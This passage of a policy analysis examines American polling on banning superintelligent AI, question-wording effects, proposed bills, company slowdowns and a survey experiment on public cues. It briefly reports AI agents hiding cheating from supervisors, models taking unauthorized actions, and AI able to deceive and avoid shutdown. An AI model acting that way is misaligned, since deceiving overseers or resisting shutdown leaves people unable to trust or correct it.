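- **A ban.** Building anything more powerful than existing AI would be illegal "for the time being", until research had shown that such systems would be safe.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
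|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |

The remaining respondents were not sure.

A ban can win by 46 points and lose by 45 in the same survey because respondents choose between only two policies in each question. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation, but standards over the ban. If everyone had these preferences, the ban would get 100 per cent in the first row and 0 per cent in the second.

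Many voters evidently do think that way. Sixty-three per cent preferred the ban to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred it to standards, so at least two-thirds of the ban's supporters in the first pairing didn't choose it in the second. The AI Policy Institute itself, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes the 63 per cent as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

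Answers about data centres followed the same pattern. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 per cent preferred to ban new ones from their community, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative came with AI safeguards. The safeguards, such as security standards and retraining for workers, would do nothing about a data centre's noise or its demand for electricity, so people seem to be reassured by rules even when those rules don't address the most obvious local complaints. The local ban still kept much more of its support than the ban on powerful AI.

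The AI Policy Institute also has a stake in the results of its polls. The release for its January polling, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), quotes an AI Policy Network official saying that "we need AI legislation now". A survey in which legislation gets more support than either a ban or unrestricted development helps the case for it. Still, the institute published the full wording of its questions, so readers can judge them for themselves.

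### Why 82 per cent can agree

In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Only 8 per cent disagreed, and the parties barely differed. But only 21 per cent would choose a ban over standards.

The two questions concern different systems, which is part of the answer. The ban would have stopped anything more powerful than the AI of June 2026, including a slightly better medical model, while the statement covers only AI smarter than humans. Someone could want progress to continue up to that point and then stop until the control problem is solved.

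The proposed standards might also amount to a ban on superintelligence, because they require safeguards that prevent AI from evading human control. If no one can make such safeguards work for a superintelligent system, a regulator who applied the standards strictly would have to forbid it. Some of the 66 per cent may have thought they were choosing such a ban, so 21 per cent probably underestimates support for banning superintelligence alone.

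But the 82 per cent is probably too high, because respondents saw no argument against the statement and people tend to agree with sentences that sound reasonable. The statement also leaves open who decides whether a company has demonstrated control, so the head of an AI company could agree with it and keep building, confident of demonstrating control later.

Most people would not let companies judge for themselves, but the size of that majority also depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 per cent. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, technology companies came fourth among the bodies people wanted to make decisions about advanced AI, behind bodies including scientific organisations and government regulators. Yet *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports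 that when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, more named the technology industry (28 per cent) than state governments (26 per cent) or Congress (24 per cent), though the government vote was split among several options. A rule that makes development conditional on proof needs someone the public trusts to judge that proof, and the public has not agreed on who that should be.

### Slower, but not stopped

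Pollsters without a stake in the issue have mostly asked about the pace of AI development. In a February survey reported in the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports almost the same figure, 64 per cent, from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September. The share was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

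Almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion, yet the share who thought AI was moving too fast was no larger than in Pew's survey. Unsure people apparently don't become critics of AI when a pollster presses them for an answer, and the majority for a slower pace looks firm.

Majority support for banning superintelligence does not extend to stopping AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of the same respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In August, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

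The Pew and AP-NORC surveys use panels recruited at random. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys online. It weighted the answers to match the electorate and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can't fully correct for differences between volunteers and everyone else, though.

The results by age give some reason for concern about opt-in samples. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 73 per cent of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. AP-NORC found the reverse, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Question wording, rather than sampling, could explain some of the difference, since Fox News found older voters keener on regulation in a random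 sample. The opt-in figures are reliable enough to show that standards beat a ban by a wide margin, but not to settle the exact margin or the results for small groups.

### Rivalry with China

Fear of losing to China could weaken the majority for restraint, because Americans care about leading in AI. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. That share is higher than Pew's 43 per cent, but it includes people who gave a lukewarm 6, so the two surveys may not disagree much.

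Neither survey required people to give anything up for leadership. In December 2025, Fox News did pose a trade-off, asking 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development, to manage risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development. However, "careful" is an attractive word, and the question did not mention that being careful might mean falling behind.

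In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters more directly about the trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the American lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. So voters want both safety and the lead, and tend to put safety first when the two conflict.

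The threat of losing the lead may not frighten people who don't believe the United States has one. Only 12 per cent of Pew Research Center respondents thought it was ahead of China in AI, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead and a third were not sure. Voters who think their country is behind might feel they have less to lose from strict rules, or might feel more pressure to catch up.

Support does look weaker when a question spells out the danger of restraining only some countries. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the objection that adversaries like China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Overall, 55 per cent were in favour and 26 per cent opposed; among Republicans, 49 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent opposed. Overall support was well below the 82 per cent who agreed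 with the one-sided statement about control, but this was not a controlled test, since no group answered the same question without the objection.

These questions are all about rules or standards, and a ban would require giving up more. Voters who accept some risk of falling behind in return for stricter rules might not accept a ban if they believed China would then build superintelligence first. Republicans seem most likely to change their minds, because 54 per cent of them consider AI leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

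### An early test of the wording

Researchers began testing how much wording affects support soon after the first public calls for an AI pause. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about an open letter proposing a pause on some AI research, using three versions of the question, and 58 to 61 per cent were in favour. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then put a more neutral version to 2,444 people from the opt-in platform Prolific. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov had mentioned more than a thousand in one version, and it explained why other technology leaders disagreed.

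Support fell to 51 per cent. Opposition was 25 per cent, only slightly above YouGov's 19 to 23, and 20 per cent were neutral. The softer supporters seem to have become neutral rather than opposed. The counter-argument may not have caused the drop, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and support was still 60 per cent. Differences between the samples might explain part of it.

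Describing the same proposal more neutrally lowered support by seven to ten points in 2023. Changing the alternatives people could choose had a much larger effect in 2026, when support for a ban differed by 42 points between the AI Policy Institute's two questions.

### How settled are these opinions?

Rethink Priorities warned that answers on such an unfamiliar subject might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot to satisfy a pollster. That is less likely now, because 76 per cent of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI by summer 2026 and only 5 per cent had heard nothing, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

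The centre also interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their answers on whether AI would be good or bad for the country correlated at 0.64 across the two interviews. Random answers would have produced a correlation near zero. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also held steady, at 65 and then 68 per cent. But the centre did not ask about a ban, and opinions on a specific policy could be less stable than general feelings about AI.

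The majority seems larger among people who know more about AI, at least when researchers test that knowledge. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI delayed until proven safe or never built, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. However, the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score may partly reflect having already heard the case for worrying.

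By contrast, 46 per cent of people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development. Many of them work in technology or use AI every day, so they may be reporting enthusiasm as much as expertise. RAND similarly found that people who called themselves familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it.

Persuasion can still change people's views a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, which included a two-sided conversation, on whether AI might destroy humanity. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. People who attend such a talk are hardly typical, and 50 per cent was a very high starting point. But if one evening can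 raise the median estimate by 20 points, a well-funded campaign against a ban might also be able to lower people's estimates.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

When Fox News asked registered voters about AI regulation in May 2026, 77 per cent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address it (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). They put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation by 80 to 19 per cent.

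AI looks much less important when voters have to name their top issue. Emerson College Polling's July survey, *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), found that 28 per cent named threats to democracy, 27 per cent the economy, 16 per cent immigration and 13 per cent healthcare. That leaves at most 16 per cent for AI and every other issue combined. But priorities can change quickly. The share naming the economy had fallen 11 points in a month.

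Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2023, 72 per cent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4 per cent thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war, the most common answer. Worry has probably grown since. Fox News found 63 per cent of voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years, and Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI have cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

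Much of this worry concerns local issues rather than superintelligence. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and summer 2026, while expectations about AI's overall effect on the country barely changed. In a Fox News poll cited in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), 70 per cent of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill may well support a ban on superintelligence when asked, but a politician could satisfy her by moving the data centre.

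### Opinion outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence is American, but a ban would also need support elsewhere, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and China has its own leading developers. None of the polls on a ban described above included people in Britain or China, so showing a majority in either country would require separate evidence. Chinese opinion would also be harder to interpret, because respondents there may hesitate to contradict their government.

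Fear of AI does not necessarily make people want less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suggest that people who call AI risky may partly mean that it is important. People might also want their own side to have a dangerous technology before its enemies do, although a correlation can't show this.

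American voters are also divided on whether to regulate AI with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, 51 per cent wanted to coordinate regulation with them and 49 per cent wanted the United States to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. A purely American ban would leave foreign developers free to continue, so this split may matter more than the bipartisan agreement on keeping AI under control.

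### Wanting restraint without expecting it

Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it. Most Americans want developers to wait for proof of safety but don't expect them to hold back permanently. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 67 per cent thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, and only 23 per cent thought that technical limits or governments would prevent it.

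There is less sign of pluralistic ignorance. Rethink Priorities asked respondents in 2023 how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13 per cent and the true figure was about 9, so people slightly overestimated how worried others were. If the same is true of a ban, publicising the polls would not show supporters that their view is more common than they thought, though company heads might still learn something from them.

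### Is this support as fragile as opinion on nuclear use?

Support for a ban on more powerful AI varied by 42 points depending on the alternative offered. Support for a nuclear strike on Iran varied by about as much when researchers raised the number of American soldiers at risk in the scenario from none to 40,000.

However, respondents in the Iran experiment abandoned restraint as its consequences grew worse, whereas most of those who abandoned the ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey chose another form of restraint. Across eight questions about federal oversight of AI, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. People consistently want AI under control but are flexible about how to achieve it.

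The group that insists on a ban is also fairly small. About half the respondents in the 2024 Iran experiment refused a nuclear strike even with 40,000 American lives at stake. For AI, 30 per cent would never allow superhuman systems and 21 per cent preferred a ban to standards, and neither group had to consider a loss nearly as vivid. This bears little resemblance to a taboo, but a conditional norm against building superintelligence before anyone can control it has much broader support.

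## How far have companies and governments acted on that majority?

By December 2026, hardly any politician or company head had backed a ban on superintelligence. Many had accepted weaker limits, such as safety tests or a slower pace of development, and some of those limits were already in force. Elites had therefore acted more on the public's wish to keep AI under control than on its support for a ban, though it is less clear that they did so because of public opinion.

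### The October 2025 statement

The broadest call for a ban is the statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. Under its terms, the prohibition would be lifted only with both scientific consensus on safety and public support, so the public could keep the ban in place by withholding support but could not end it without scientists' agreement. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

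According to Transformer, the signers included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, both former national security officials, signed too. The list is politically broad, but few of these people had any say over what AI companies build.

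No leader of an AI company had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence as of October 2025, according to the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The leaders of all the major companies had signed an earlier statement that warned of the risk to humanity's existence but asked for no restrictions. Of these leaders, only Elon Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

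At that time, the White House did not accept even the warning. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, had recently dismissed the idea that AI posed an existential risk. David Sacks, who led its AI policy, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI's risks.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The October statement was milder because it would lift the prohibition once its two conditions were met.

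According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the Act's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance, that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the Act would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

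Some existing systems might already meet these tests. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could qualify as artificial general intelligence. During the July break-ins, OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, so a court might well find that current models can deceive humans. On a strict reading, the Act would outlaw products companies already sell, which makes it harder for those companies to support it.

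The penalties would include prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter.

The Act would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would then work as a licensing system for everything short of superintelligence. Developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a system to the public.

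Reports differ on whether the sponsors have introduced the Act. MeriTalk wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but his Senate office called it "forthcoming legislation" in that day's release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. When the sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September, Roll Call reported that the bill was "as-yet unnumbered". Congress numbers a bill when a member introduces it, so the sponsors had probably not introduced the Act by then.

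Roll Call and the Associated Press account in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Act, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for limits on the technology, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". If even this group won't endorse the Act, the sponsors will struggle to win over legislators who worry less about AI.

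In early December, California legislators received SB 11, a bill that would impose an outright moratorium, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Bills that would regulate advanced AI

Three other proposals in Congress have attracted more attention from AI policy specialists. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted "three serious frontier AI bills on the table" on 4 December, where "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time. The ban was not among them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the ban.

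| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would check models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |
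| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A new federal department | All superintelligence, and other advanced development until rules exist |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a ban. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources used to develop them, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect allow officials to ban fully automated AI research. If superintelligence can only come from AI systems that design their successors, such a rule might prevent it for as long as officials kept the rule in force. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

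The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests how hard it is to strengthen such a bill and keep both parties behind it. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the original version in July (Jay Obernolte's House office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was part of a wider framework that would also have overridden many state AI laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that framework the best federal one yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because of the loss of state laws. In November, Trahan released a version that lets states go further than federal law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). By December, she was still talking to Obernolte, but no Republican had formally joined the new bill.

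California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they require companies to disclose and prepare rather than to stop. Another California bill, SB 27, would go much further. Mowshowitz writes that it would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, would delay the use of new models in that research, and might cap capabilities outright. He thinks the bill would have been well outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier.

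Even supporters of a ban have asked Congress for measures short of one. In September, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The coalition called these measures "the minimum threshold" in its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute did not give up its demand for a prohibition by signing, but it evidently considers standards easier to get.

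### Companies that slow down but do not stop

In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees write only that the world "may need the option to buy time". They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter's careful wording helped attract senior people. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer among the signers, and reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By the evening of its release, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn and cover only the first day, so they are weak evidence of how many employees disagreed.

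The signers want different things. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague wrote that he did not favour stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed this way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

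Companies have also held back some of their own work. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models acted without authorisation, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI paused only parts of its development after the July break-ins. Pachocki wrote afterwards that no company had made enough progress on safety "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

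Amodei went further on 30 November and announced that Anthropic would start training its next generation of models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones.

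In the threshold model, Anthropic's threshold for a six-week delay was zero, although it would want every other leading developer to join a full pause. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, so the delay is a real sacrifice, but one Anthropic can make and still compete.

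Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for delaying training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but it would reassure a chief executive who feared that any delay would ruin the company's share price.

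Amodei also wants Congress to impose limits on the whole industry, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors without human help. Critics doubt how far Anthropic would go. In October, a draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers leaked. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more than that draft seems to have offered and says that states should remain free to go further in most areas.

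Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves, and notes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his own company was in the lead. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. This objection is stronger against voluntary coordination than against the legislation Amodei proposes, which would let government agencies block his company's models too.

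### The White House and the case against a ban

President Trump has rejected international control of AI. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" the technology and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He uses "superintelligence" more loosely than the sponsors of the ban do. He told his audience that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. In official documents, "super intelligence" may therefore mean advanced AI in general.

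A week later, Trump and six companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced a government task force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). On 3 December, its chairs and the company leaders set their first deadlines, though the accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House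 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The government has also restricted some AI products without a new law. Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These are the clearest cases so far of the government forcing AI companies to hold something back, but they restricted the use of finished models, not the development of more capable ones.

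The most common argument against a ban is that the country that builds the most advanced AI first will have a decisive advantage, so a democracy that stops would hand that advantage to an authoritarian rival. This view has support in both parties. When Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution on American leadership in AI, Coons said that the country's "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race" (WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*).

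Sanders and Casar would reply that their Act directs the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping of China on a ban. But the domestic pause would begin whether or not there was an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry objected to this. Their objection is strong if China would carry on and could control what it built, but winning the race would bring no advantage if nobody could control a superintelligent system.

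Amodei also opposes a pause because AI could bring great benefits and because he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits are a stronger argument against the pause in the Sanders–Casar Act than against a ban on superintelligence alone, because many of them might come from less powerful systems. Casar himself expects AI to lead to medical breakthroughs. The main disagreement is over whether superintelligence can be safe, and the signers of the October statement think developers should have to prove that first.

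Other opponents worry about giving the government so much power. When two senators proposed a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI in 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to the magazine Reason. An agency with such a veto could block useful systems out of excessive caution or use its power for political ends. By July 2026, Ball was working at OpenAI and had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

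### Does slowing down count as accepting a ban?

Slowing down does not amount to accepting a permanent prohibition, which Amodei explicitly rejects. The White House and the leading companies intend to keep developing more capable AI. Anthropic's delay has a planned end, although Amodei says he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

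Most of the public supports a milder rule, that nobody should build superintelligence before people can control it. These elites accept part of that rule, but it is harder to say whether they accept all of it. Before 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause under some conditions if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and Sanders's office presents the Act as a way to make them keep those promises. Amodei now proposes a law that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

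The remaining difference is whether development continues when nobody is sure it is safe. The October statement would forbid it until scientists and the public are convinced, while the proposals from companies and most legislators would allow it until an evaluator or official finds a specific danger. Someone who doubts that tests can detect the danger in time will see the second approach as a substitute for a ban. The wording supports this reading. Axios calls "pacing" a more anodyne term, and Mowshowitz, who welcomed the employees' letter, thinks that avoiding "pause" and "shutdown" helped it win signatures.

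But a slowdown could also make a ban easier to adopt later. To enforce a ban, a government would need evaluators inside companies, and ways to measure dangerous capabilities and check what other countries were doing. The employees' letter and the SAFE AI Act would help build some of these. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards checking on other countries.

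Finnemore and Sikkink treat a government's explanation of why it must break a rule as a sign that the rule is gaining force. In 2025, White House officials denied that there was a serious danger, so they had nothing to excuse. In 2026, Amodei felt the need to explain at length why his company would not pause. By that standard, Amodei shows weak acceptance of the norm, and Trump, who boasts of leading the race, shows hardly any.

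### The reasons that elites give

Company leaders mostly cite the technology and its dangers. In his September essay, Amodei argues from the speed of progress and the growing risks. The employees' letter discusses automated research and competitive pressure and doesn't mention polls. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after specific incidents, although Amodei said no incident caused the November delay. Bullock attributes the change in the Trump administration to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

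Politicians cite the public more often, but usually to support something weaker than a ban. Representative Ro Khanna said Americans were "deeply concerned about the future of AI" when he called for inspections and safety standards agreed with China. In opinion pieces for Transformer, Trahan argued that Democrats should provide the guardrails voters wanted, while the Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted safeguards that would still let America move fast. Even Sanders, who says the American people must determine the future of AI, justifies his Act mainly by citing the July incidents and the companies' broken promises.

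The timing of these decisions is better evidence of what caused them than the reasons leaders give. A company head may prefer to sound responsible rather than frightened of voters, and a politician may claim public support for something she already wanted. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly barely changed between February and late September 2026. In those months, the White House stopped dismissing the risks, the government held back several models, and two leading companies paused some of their training. Such a stable majority cannot by itself explain these decisions, though it may have made politicians quicker to respond once the incidents began.

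## When does public opinion move the people who decide?

The order of events in 2026 cannot show what politicians would have done if the public had wanted something else. Survey experiments on officials and legislators give better evidence. Researchers tell some participants that the public favours an action and others that the public opposes it, then compare the two groups' advice. Political scientists call this information a public cue.

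### An invented poll and a nuclear strike

Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Stephen Herzog and Marek Vranka ran the first such experiment on nuclear weapons and published it in 2025 as *Atomic Responsiveness*. Their participants were 103 members of the British parliament, and 420 American and 406 British government employees who work on policy. Each played the national security adviser and read three invented intelligence memos.

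In one memo, the president or prime minister warns Iran that any use of chemical weapons will bring a devastating nuclear response. Iran attacks American or British bases with nerve agents anyway, killing about 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. Nuclear missiles would probably destroy Iran's chemical weapons but cause significant collateral damage. Conventional missiles would cause less damage but have only a moderate chance of success. The government is divided. Depending on the version of the memo, a poll taken before the attack shows either that 81 per cent of citizens would support nuclear retaliation or that 81 per cent would oppose it.

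Participants said how likely they were to advise a nuclear strike, and how likely their own leader was to prefer one. In another memo, Pakistan had dropped four small nuclear bombs on Indian troops in Kashmir, and participants judged whether India's prime minister would retaliate with nuclear weapons. The table shows the share who answered "likely", first when the public opposed nuclear use and then when the public favoured it.

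| | US employees | UK employees | UK parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 34% → 57% | 26% → 42% | 19% → 35% |
| Own leader would prefer a strike on Iran | 48% → 67% | 37% → 59% | 23% → 36% |
| India's leader would retaliate with nuclear weapons | 61% → 82% | 58% → 83% | 64% → 77% |

Public opinion affected the participants' advice but did not determine it. Most of the British participants would not recommend a strike even when 81 per cent of the public supported it, and a third of the American employees would recommend one even when 81 per cent opposed it.

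The two Iran results for parliamentarians were not statistically significant, though the one on advice came close (p = .054). If the researchers split the 103 parliamentarians about evenly, the rise from 19 to 35 per cent is about eight people. The employee samples are larger but less elite, and few of the people in them are likely to brief a president. The researchers recruited them on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take surveys.

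The invented majorities were also very large. Going from 81 per cent against to 81 per cent in favour is a swing of about 62 points, and real opinion hardly ever moves that far. The highest support for a ban on superintelligence in any of the polls was 68 per cent. If advice changed in proportion to opinion, moving from an evenly split public to 68 per cent in favour would change the advice of about seven in every hundred American employees and five in every hundred British ones. This is a rough calculation based on a different subject, but it suggests that public opinion would influence advice slightly, not dictate it.

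Civil servants responded to polls about as strongly as parliamentarians did, even though they do not stand for election, so fear of losing a seat cannot be the only reason elites pay attention to public opinion. The civil servants may have been thinking of their leader's career, or they may believe that a democratic government should do what the public wants. The researchers acknowledge that their results cannot separate political calculation from a sincere commitment to representation.

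### When the other side has already struck

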